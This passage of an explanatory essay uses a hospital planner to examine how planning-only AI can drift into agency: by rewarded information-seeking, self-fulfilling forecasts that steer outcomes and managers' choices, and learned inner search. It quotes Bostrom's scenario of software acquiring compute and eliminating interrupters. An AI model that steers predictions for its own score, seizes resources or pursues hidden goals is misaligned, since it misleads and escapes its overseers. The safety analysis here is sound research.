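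In what the survey paper's title calls agentic reinforcement learning, the model receives an observation after each output and training adds up the rewards over the whole episode. A request for the hospital survey is then worth 7.6 minus any reward lost by asking, and training favours it over A whenever that loss is below 1.6. The planner then learns to ask, although it learns to guess about the same hospital in the other setup. MONA falls in between, because a request earns credit only if the overseer can see in advance that it will help.

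### Steps toward acting for information

Information-seeking runs from a line in a plan to something close to running the hospital.

| Step | Hospital example | Training that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a test in the plan | The plan starts with a survey and gives a different next step for each result | Any reward for how well the whole plan works, or reviewers who favour tests |
| Asking the user | The planner asks a manager which wards start late | Training on whole conversations, with credit for the later answer |
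| Calling a search tool | The planner queries the roster database | A reward for the final answer, in episodes that include searches |
| Choosing training data | The planner picks the old cases it will learn from next | A reward for accuracy after the learning |
| Running experiments | The planner changes the rosters on randomly chosen wards | A reward added up over a series of trials |
| Acquiring resources to learn more | The planner rents computers or obtains other hospitals' records | A long-run reward with no charge for resources, where the system is able to obtain them |

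A planner can recommend a test without any contact with the world. Ahmed and Salow think that "look before you leap" should be replaced by the advice to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and a branching plan does that. The planner can write a single plan to run the survey, then rebuild the timetable if respondents blame scheduling and hire nurses otherwise, though the manager can still cross out the survey. That plan is worth the full 7.6, and even single-step training can reward it if the reward depends on how the whole plan turns out.

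A person can decline to answer the planner's questions, but a search tool removes that check because the planner's requests go straight to the database. *Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers* describes rules that the non-profit LawZero has proposed for such tools. A database lookup usually changes nothing at the hospital, but an experiment changes patients' treatment, so a planner that runs its own experiments has become an executor.

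The last step worried Bostrom. In a passage that Gwern quotes, he imagines software that plans its own search for a solution, and whose plan begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who might interrupt. Such a plan has high value of information in the ordinary sense, because more computing power would improve the answer. As with the survey request, whether a system would act on the plan depends on whether it has a channel for doing so and whether some process selects for using that channel.

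### Steering and probing at once

Experiments are hard to separate from ordinary actions, because ordinary actions also reveal how the world works. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum studied this problem in 1960 and 1961 and called it *dual control*. A controller that acts on a system it doesn't fully understand has to steer the system and also probe it in order to steer better later.

Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, explain it with a system that has one variable:

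$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k.$$

For the hospital, *x* could be the backlog, *u* the amount of weekend operating and *ξ* random noise. The controller doesn't know *b*, the effect of weekend operating, but has an estimate *μ* with variance *σ²*. If it considers only the next step, its best action is

$$u = -\frac{a \mu x}{c + \sigma^2 + \mu^2}$$

where *c* is the cost of acting. After it has acted, its uncertainty about *b* becomes

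$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma^2 Q}{u^2 \sigma^2 + Q}$$

where *Q* is the variance of the noise.

Suppose *a*, *x*, *μ*, *c* and *Q* all equal 1, and *σ²* is 100. The controller acts with a strength of about 0.01, and its uncertainty falls from 100 to 99. Acting with a strength of 1 would have cut it to about 1. Because the controller is uncertain, it acts too weakly to learn much, so it stays uncertain. Control theorists call this the "turn-off phenomenon".

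This caution is optimal for a controller that looks only one step ahead, because it has no later decision that new information could improve. Klenske and Hennig show that deliberate probing requires a horizon of at least two steps. Finding the best mixture of steering and probing is intractable for most systems, so engineers use approximations. In a simulation in *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026), the controller stays idle for three steps because exploring is not yet worthwhile, then randomises its action for one step and quickly learns the unknown parameter.

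The hospital has no reason to probe if it would learn the same amount from every plan. In *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, Corva (2026) works through a case in which a sensor is equally accurate everywhere, so staying put and moving away yield the same amount of information. If the sensor gets worse with distance, staying put yields about 0.55 units of information and moving away about 0.17. Similarly, if the private clinic keeps poor records, the hospital would learn less about what works by sending patients there.

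Dual control makes individual steps harder to approve. A planner trained over many weeks might recommend opening eight theatres on one Saturday partly because the result would be informative, and the recommendation would look the same as one meant only to shorten the list. If the planner calculates its scores explicitly, the display could show each step's score with and without the value of what the hospital would learn. A trained network that outputs its recommendation directly has no such scores to display.

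### Models trained to search

Recent experiments show that training over whole episodes teaches language models to seek information. *ReSearch* (2025) gave models a Wikipedia search tool and rewarded them only for answering correctly and using the right format. This was enough to teach them to search while they reasoned. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) tried an additional reward for retrieving relevant pages and found that increasing it made final performance worse.

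In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it on a single set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. They did nine runs, with three random seeds for each of three versions of the reward. One version rewarded only an exactly correct answer, and the other two gave partial credit for overlapping words.

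The researchers then tested the model on seven sets of questions, six of them new to it. The untrained model's answers exactly matched the reference answers 9.2% of the time on average, and the best trained run reached 35.2%. They used the same test questions to choose the best point in each run, which inflates the results somewhat, but even the weakest run reached about 25%.

In the longest run with partial credit alone, the number of searches per question fell from 6.6 to 3.4 while accuracy rose. In the matching run, which rewarded only exact answers, it ended at 6.2. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that the limit on length explains the difference. An attempt that reached the limit without answering scored zero, so partial credit gave the model a reason to stop and answer. Under the stricter reward, a nearly correct answer scored zero as well. *SEM* (2025) discourages searching directly,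 by penalising a model that searches when its first answer was already good. Developers can therefore control how much a model searches by setting how much searching lowers its reward.

### Models trained to ask

Models have needed more deliberate training to ask people questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from complete requests made by users of a commercial assistant. Some versions hid what the user wanted done, and others also left out details. Seven models not trained for this task, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked a question in response to at most 10.8% of these vague requests.

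The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with a simulated user who revealed a missing fact only when the model asked about it. Each question's reward combined the number of facts it obtained with the average value of the conversations that could follow. To reduce computation, they mapped out the possible conversations before training began.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks when the goal is unclear | Asks when details are missing too | Asks when the request is complete |
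|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Instructed to ask | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Trained to imitate the best conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask almost indiscriminately, while training taught it to tell when a question was needed. Without the forward-looking part of the reward, the model's final answers covered less of the information the user had in mind, scoring 0.58 and 0.60 on the two kinds of vague request instead of 0.64 and 0.67. The model trained without that part resembles the one-step controller, except that a reward for each fact kept it asking.

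Imitation worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning here, but the researchers had selected the conversations by their rewards. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), training on synthetic conversations lowered a Qwen model's score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.46, but reinforcement learning raised it to 0.65. *SpeakRL* (2025) also used reinforcement learning to teach clarifying questions and raised success on MultiWOZ, a set of tasks such as making bookings, from 25.63% to 46.17%.

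Models trained to ask clarifying questions also ask more often when requests are unfamiliar, though the effect is weak. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained Qwen model on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that includes ambiguous ones. It asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1% before training. A Gemma model trained the same way rose from 1.1% to 34.4%. On MultiWOZ, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 11.4% to 24.7% and the Gemma model's from 15.1% to 17.8%. Real users may benefit less, because the simulated users in training always cooperated.

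In these results, models trained to seek information also did so on new questions, through the same channel they had used in training. Neither Jayadas and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report whether a model trained to search began asking people for wider access, or whether one trained to ask began using other tools more. The hospital could test this by training one copy of its planner to ask questions, then giving that copy and a copy without that training a database login that neither had used in training. It could then compare how often each logs in when a manager is available to answer.

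### Will agents out-think tools?

Gwern expects the pressure to go much further than searching and asking. Systems that can choose their data, computation and experiments will, on his account, out-think systems that cannot, because the methods that learn to control the world can also learn how to learn. (His separate economic argument appears in *How planners are connected to action in practice*.)

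A learner can benefit greatly from choosing its own data. Suppose a ward starts to cancel operations when staffing falls below a threshold, which could be any of 1,000 levels. A learner that tests levels at random needs on the order of 1,000 results to find the threshold, while one that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs about 10. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which learned from records of human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

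But many of his examples involve no action outside the computer. A network with *attention* selects which parts of its input to focus on, and one with *adaptive computation* runs longer on harder problems. AlphaGo could generate its own games because the rules of Go can be programmed. A planner can use all of these methods and still only display text. The claim is a problem for planning-only AI mainly where the useful data do not exist until somebody acts, as with the staffing threshold.

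Gwern also offers a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always imitate a tool by taking no action except to communicate, so it does as well as the tool where actions don't help and can do better where they do. As in Good's theorem, adding options cannot make the best option worse. Gwern adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from exploring.

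An ideal agent would turn down a survey that cost more than 1.6, so costs alone don't defeat the argument. But training does not produce ideal agents. Gwern grants that agents can be harder to build and take more computation to train. In the experiments of Jayadas and colleagues, the model trained only on exact answers was the most accurate of the three when it finished after two searches. However, being able to keep searching hurt it because it had not learned when to stop. It failed to finish 22.8% of its attempts at the harder questions, compared with 5.0% for the most reliable version.

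The argument also covers only what the score measures. If the hospital scores its planner on the waiting list alone, letting it run experiments cannot lower the best achievable score, but the best-scoring experiment might leave some patients in pain for months so that the planner can observe the result. An agent can imitate a tool, but training for the highest score will make it do so only where acting would not raise the score. An owner who wants it to behave like a tool in other cases has to withhold the means of acting or penalise their use in the score.

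How much the hospital loses by doing so depends on how many observations it needs and how quickly. It loses nothing on the survey, because a branching plan carried out by staff is worth the same 7.6. Finding the staffing threshold takes about ten trials, and managers could approve those one at a time. They could not approve each of a million choices about which record to study next. But those choices change nothing on the wards, so the hospital could automate them and still require a person to approve every trial that affects a patient.

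## How predictions can come to steer what they predict

A planner that runs no trials can still change what happens at the hospital, because people read its forecasts. It has to predict the results of plans to rank them, and staff may react to a prediction before managers have chosen a plan. "Stable" here means that a planner trained for accuracy keeps reporting what will happen and does not learn to favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

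### Two accurate forecasts for one clinic

Suppose one of the hospital's clinics is short of money, and managers ask the planner how likely the clinic is to close within a year. If the planner forecasts a 20% chance, the staff stay, and the chance of closure is 20%. If it forecasts 95%, the staff leave for other jobs, and the chance becomes 95%. Either forecast would be accurate, and neither depends on the persuasive wording discussed in *How the training signal can turn a planner into an agent*.

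*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank judges that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a driver brakes after a collision warning.

Let *f(p)* be the probability that the clinic closes after the planner publishes the forecast *p*. A forecast is *self-consistent* if *f(p)* = *p*, as it is for both 0.2 and 0.95. The squared error of a forecast is (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the clinic closes and 0 if it stays open. For a self-consistent forecast, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.16 when *p* is 0.2 and 0.0475 when *p* is 0.95. The forecast of 0.95 has a lower expected error because a nearly certain event is easier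 to predict.

If a hospital tried a different version of the planner at each of two such clinics and kept the more accurate one, it would therefore keep the version that forecast 95% in 95% of cases. By Kenton and colleagues' test, that version together with the selection is an agent, because the hospital would no longer have this reason to favour it if staff stopped reacting to forecasts.

### The Predict-O-Matic

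Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a machine built only to predict accurately. An intern realises that people will act on its predictions, so some questions will have several answers that would each come true if the machine gave them, and argues that the machine must choose between them. A mathematician objects that training only moves the machine's answers towards what happened, without comparing possible futures, and that the answers might even cycle. An economist thinks the machine may work like a market, in which the parts that predict best gain influence. A part could then gain influence by bringing about events that the other parts failed to predict.

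Demski did not confidently endorse any of these views. But the intern and the mathematician can both be right, because they are describing different kinds of training. If the planner publishes *p*, its expected squared error is

$$E(p) = f(p)(1-p)^2 + (1-f(p))\,p^2,$$

and the effect of a small change in the forecast is

$$E'(p) = 2\,(p - f(p)) + f'(p)(1-2p).$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true probability. The second exists only because the forecast affects the clinic. When forecasts tend to fulfil themselves, the second term raises forecasts that are above 50% and lowers those that are below, since both changes make the outcome more predictable. The mathematician's kind of training responds only to the first term, while the intern's responds to both.

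### Old records, retraining and selection

A second clinic shows the difference. It closes with probability 0.7 if nobody publishes a forecast, and with probability 0.7 + 0.2(*p* − 0.5) if the planner publishes *p*. (This puts numbers into an example that Perdomo and colleagues give about a biased coin.)

| How the hospital trains the planner | Forecast | True chance of closure | Expected squared error |
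|---|---|---|---|
| Fits it once to old records | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.194 |
| Retrains it on new results until the forecast settles | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.188 |
| Keeps the version with the lowest error after release | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.183 |

The outcomes in old records happened before the planner made any forecasts, so its answers in training can't change them. After release, its forecasts are slightly wrong because they don't account for their own influence, but training has not rewarded the planner for having that influence. However, Hudson (2024) warns in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on history may recognise after release that its answers affect events, and that its training never settled how it should respond.

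Each time the hospital retrains the model, it fits the new version to the results that followed the previous version's forecasts. For the second clinic, the forecast goes from 0.70 to 0.74 to 0.748 and settles at 0.75. Perdomo and colleagues call this end point *performatively stable*, which means only that retraining again would produce the same model. They proved that retraining reaches such a point if the error measure is well behaved and the world does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise, the model may never settle.

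When several forecasts are self-consistent, the one that retraining reaches depends on where it starts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's forecasts of a bank run, which are self-consistent at 10%, 60% and 90%. Retraining drifts down to 10% if it starts just below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts just above. Retraining methods can even settle on the forecast with the *highest* expected error, as a case in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows.

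Selection after release favors forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, even when they exaggerate its probability. In the table, it produces a forecast of 83% for a clinic whose true chance of closing is 77%. A hospital could apply this pressure just by renewing its contract with whichever supplier had the best record. Hudson lists other ways it could arise unintentionally, including a model searching possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score.

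### Adding selection to a short-sighted learner

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what happens when developers add selection to ordinary training. In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error in one round to make a later round easier.

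The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts a full point in the next round, so a learner that always defects averages −0.5 points per round and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the training to count only the current round, which should teach the learner to defect.

Learners trained the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. They kept the same measure of performance, and each learner's own training was still based only on the current round. Yet with large populations, the learners often failed both tests. More frequent selection also led to more failures.

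Selection caused failures even when it happened after every round and so could not reward a plan for later rounds. Krueger and colleagues suspect the cause was a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is now collecting the benefit. Leaving out selection is not a complete safeguard, because Q-learning, a different learning method, failed in 10 of 30 runs without it, although only from a starting point the researchers had chosen to make failure possible.

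They also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases that type of user's interest in similar ones, and users become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they like what it shows them. Over 20 trials, selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Among equally accurate recommenders, selection caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy but less below it, apparently because weak predictors could not exploit their influence.

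The researchers tried to fix this with *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's influence benefits whichever learner comes next. This reduced failures in the two simple tests to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every round, in which learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not help in the news simulation, where the copies came to differ and needed different predictions. It wouldn't help with the clinic either, because a closure forecast changes the outcome it is scored on before any swap can take place.

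These environments were designed to reward influence, so they show that selection can find such an advantage but not how large the advantage is in practice. It could be small. Suppose only one forecast in 50 concerns something like the first clinic, and two versions of the planner are otherwise equally good. The version that closes clinics then has an average error only 0.1125 / 50 = 0.00225 lower. If squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the versions answer separate sets of questions, the hospital would pick that version about 60% of the time after 1,000 forecasts each, and 84% of the time after 16,000. The selection pressure is therefore weak when a hospital changes supplier every few years, and much stronger when a developer automatically compares versions on millions of results.

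### Accurate models that harm patients

A forecast can also do harm without any selection for influence. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model on old records to predict survival, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but those tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who die early from those who live longer.

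Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient and doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was introduced. They also proved that if the model's stated probabilities are correct both before and after the hospital starts using it, then either the treatments stayed the same or the changes had no effect on patients. Some of a useful model's forecasts should therefore become wrong once doctors start using it.

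More thorough accuracy checks might not catch the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial in which randomly chosen doctors see the forecasts, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. The hospital could do the same with clinics by showing closure forecasts to the staff of some, chosen at random, and comparing how many clinics close in each group.

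### Can a better scoring rule help?

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as forecasts don't affect outcomes. The logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text, is another. For every strictly proper rule, Oesterheld and colleagues found cases like the second clinic, where forecasts affect outcomes and the only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, scored by squared error, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

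For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can choose a scoring rule that makes this gap as small as they like. But the rule then has to penalize the same error far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and a model trained on it may predict poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

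Even an ideal scoring rule for yes-or-no questions would not remove the pressure to steer. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if there are several self-consistent forecasts, the rule favours either the highest or the lowest. The planner would report the clinic's chances honestly but still have a reason to prefer one outcome for the clinic.

Another approach is to have the model make a separate forecast for each action people might take, as the hospital's planner does for each plan. The forecast then no longer affects the outcome once managers have chosen, but it can still influence which plan they choose. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) that fits the hospital well. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If the planner forecasts both rates accurately, managers choose A, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If it forecasts only a 20%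 chance of success for A, they choose B, and its expected squared error falls to 0.1875. Managers never find out that the forecast for A was wrong, because they never try A.

Hudson's solution is to have two planners forecast every plan and to score each planner on how much more accurate it is than the other. A planner no longer gains by steering managers to B, because the other planner can predict B just as easily. If managers go by the more favourable forecast for each plan, they use an honest planner's 50% for A rather than the other's 20%. They then choose A, and the dishonest planner loses by 0.09 on average. Hudson proved that this kind of competition leads managers to the best plan, and that a scoring rule without it can do so only if the rule builds in preferences about outcomes.

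Hudson also tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Training deliberately took account of how forecasts affected the user's choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions rose and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving at about the same point. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. However, the proof assumes that both planners know the true probabilities, and planners with different information might behave differently.

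### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a medical AI should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. A design by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, gives them no weight at all. In their *counterfactual oracle*, managers ask about something measurable, such as whether the clinic will be open in a year. The planner writes its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it, and a random draw then decides. Usually, the planner's turn ends with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do managers see the answer. Occasionally, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits a year, and scores it automatically with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

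$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *S* is the scoring rule, *F* is what happens, *o* is the answer, and *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise.

The best answer is therefore the true probability in a world where nobody reads it. Suppose the first clinic closes with probability 0.3 when there is no forecast. A hidden forecast of 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.21. Raising the hidden forecast to 0.95 increases that error to 0.63, because it frightens nobody into leaving. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram, in which the effects of people reading an answer no longer lie on any path to the reward, so the planner gains nothing by influencing them.

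Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of permitted answers. This may prevent the oracle from persuading people to release it, but it would not protect the clinic, because "likely to close" could be one of the permitted answers.

The counterfactual oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the hospital hides one answer in 100, it has to ask 50,000 questions to get 500 scored examples, and it goes without advice on those 500. The method also requires that managers not put a question whose answer was hidden to a second oracle. If the first oracle could anticipate that they would, its best answer would take account of how people respond to the second one's forecast, and forecasts would again influence the outcomes being predicted.

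People's reactions to the AI's answers also slightly change the world those answers describe. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When investors saw a forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast for that company, one that would come true when published, was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

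For warnings, this gap is an advantage. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A forecast that the clinic will probably close if nobody hears about the danger is useful because managers can then save it. The same work proposes a variant in which answers go unread only in the imagined world that the planner uses for its calculations. That avoids hiding real answers, but the forecast then depends on how well the planner models a world without it. (LawZero's Scientist AI, which *Training a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its answers* describes, is another attempt to stop a predictor from gaining by its influence.)

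Plans are harder to handle than forecasts because the outcome must show how good the answer was even when nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle can usefully predict whether a treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment even when the answer is hidden. The hospital could do this for a forecast about Saturday operating by opening the theatres on Saturdays without looking at the forecast. But a new plan has no result to score unless something carries it out unread, and people were supposed to read every plan from a planning-only system before it was carried out.

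## Whether goals can form inside the planner

Selection favours steering events only if the measure of success rewards it. A more speculative worry is that the hospital could reward only the quality of the plans and still get a planner that pursues a goal of its own. Here, a planner is "stable" if any search that training builds into it serves only the request it has been given.

### An optimiser nobody asked for

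*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what people optimise a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. In the paper, a system is an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some criterion represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because its designer looked for a shape that would do so, but the cap is not an optimiser because it does not search. An *inner optimiser* (the paper's term is "mesa-optimizer") is a trained network that does search in this way, although nobody specified the goal of its search.

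Training rewards a network for its outputs, so it cannot directly select the criterion the network uses to search. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, a network that searches for doors and one that searches for red things earn the same reward. Their behavior differs only when somebody builds a maze with blue doors. Similarly, the hospital's planner might search for plans that increase the number of completed operations, because in training more operations always meant a shorter waiting list. Later it might recommend splitting each knee replacement into two procedures, which would raise the number of operations without shortening the list.

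That planner would give bad advice, but it could still be a tool that ranks plans by the wrong criterion. It can become an agent with its own goal only if four things are true.

| What has to be true | What it would mean at the hospital | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The network has learned to search | It compares possible plans internally before writing one | Good for small game-playing networks, partial for language models |
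| The search serves a goal about the world | It chooses its text so that the real number of operations rises | Indirect: some models choose answers to suit a grader |
| The goal reaches beyond one request | It gives a worse plan today to get a better result next month | The experiments described below do not test this |
| The model can tell that its outputs have effects | It represents staff or reviewers as reacting to its text | Good: some models reason explicitly about their graders |

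### Why training might build a search

Hubinger and colleagues give a small model of when search pays. Suppose the hospital sends its planner *N* kinds of request, and each kind needs a completely different approach. Training has *P* units of effort to spend. It can spend them on rules of thumb, but then it has to divide them among the *N* kinds. Or it can spend *f(x)* units on building a search that contributes *x* units to every request. The best amount of search is the *x* that maximises

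$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

To put numbers on this, let *P* be 10,000 and let the cost of building the search be *x*².

| Kinds of request | Best amount of search | Effort per request with that search | Effort per request with rules of thumb alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |

In what Hubinger and colleagues call a toy model, a planner that handles two kinds of request gets almost nothing from search, while one that handles 200 gets twice as much from search as from rules. The model assumes that a search is equally hard to build however varied the requests are. Still, it suggests that a planner for waiting lists alone is less likely to contain an inner optimiser than a general-purpose one.

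They also argue that training tends to favour simple programs, and that a search can be a very short description of complicated behaviour. Listing every turn through one long maze takes more space than describing a method that solves any maze, so training on a single maze could in principle produce a general maze solver. A limit on computing time makes search less likely, because search is slow. But if a search does appear, the same limit favours crude goals that are quick to check, such as the number of operations.

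This was all theoretical. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave no example of a dangerous inner optimiser and said the conditions for producing one were very poorly understood.

### Search in networks that nobody told to search

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a search procedure or a model of how the boxes move.

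The researchers trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the character would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the next box would leave it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network was representing its future moves. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked.

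A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the network used what their probes found. They built 200 levels with a short and a long path for the character, and 200 with a short and a long path for a box. They altered the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and to mark the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using untrained probes.

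| Layer altered | Character takes the long path (untrained probe) | Box takes the long path (untrained probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The untrained probes gave very uneven results, but the gap is large in nearly every case. The network also made better plans when the researchers forced it to stand still for five steps before moving, and it gained this ability at about the point in training when the internal plans appeared. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) then partly explained the mechanism in a Sokoban network. Certain channels store future moves, and learned connections between them extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles send a negative signal back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.

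Chess networks show something similar but less clear-cut. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found look-ahead in some positions in the network that suggests moves for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned habits can override look-ahead, so a network's look-ahead may not determine what it does.

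Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for planning in language models than reading future words with a probe. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if the model goes on to write "accountant". Of the five sizes they analysed, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Switching off the features that represented the planned word made models that had chosen correctly do worse on these cases, and multiplying those features by five made failing models do much better.

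This is planning one or two words ahead. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often had a rhyme ready early but seldom shaped the line to fit it. Earlier researchers had found planning further ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" and wrote a line about hunger that led up to that word. *What's the plan?* (2026) found some planning for rhymes and for answers to questions even in the smallest models it tested, and showed that adjusting a model's internal activity could change its plan.

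### What the search is for

A system can plan internally without having a goal about the world. The Sokoban network searches for routes across a board, and it formed plans even on boards that did not contain its own character. Qwen's search, if it is a search, concerns the next few words of a sentence. The hospital's planner could likewise search thousands of imagined rosters, score the imagined waiting lists, and print the best roster without choosing any word for its effect on the real waiting list.

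*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* argues that hard tasks close this gap. Nobody can describe a cure for cancer as a list of steps, so developers have to describe the result they want. An AI that reliably achieves that result must be able to recognise which actions lead to it. The paper calls a goal consequentialist if success depends only on the future state of the world, not on which actions led to it.

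This is a good argument that a capable planner must evaluate outcomes, but it doesn't show that the planner must try to bring them about. The planner that Ngo described to Yudkowsky evaluates outcomes in hypothetical cases and then stops. The argument is stronger for a system that replans through years of real research, because the planner and its executor have to pursue the result together.

The same report argues that training on behaviour leaves many possible goals open. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues more generally that limited data, computing power and model size all leave a gap between the objective developers specify and what the model learns. This doesn't necessarily give the model a rival goal. In one of the paper's examples, a vision model learned to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears on an unusual background. The model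 has learned the wrong rule, but it isn't trying to achieve anything.

Observers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model has a goal or is following a wrong rule. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal, it took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

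The model in these runs may have a small goal of collecting keys, or it may just as well have a habit from text about games, where keys usually matter. Arghal and colleagues also probed the model's internal activity and found a rough map of the grid, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This helps to rule out that the model was simply lost, but it doesn't show why the model went for the key.

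### Predicting people who have goals

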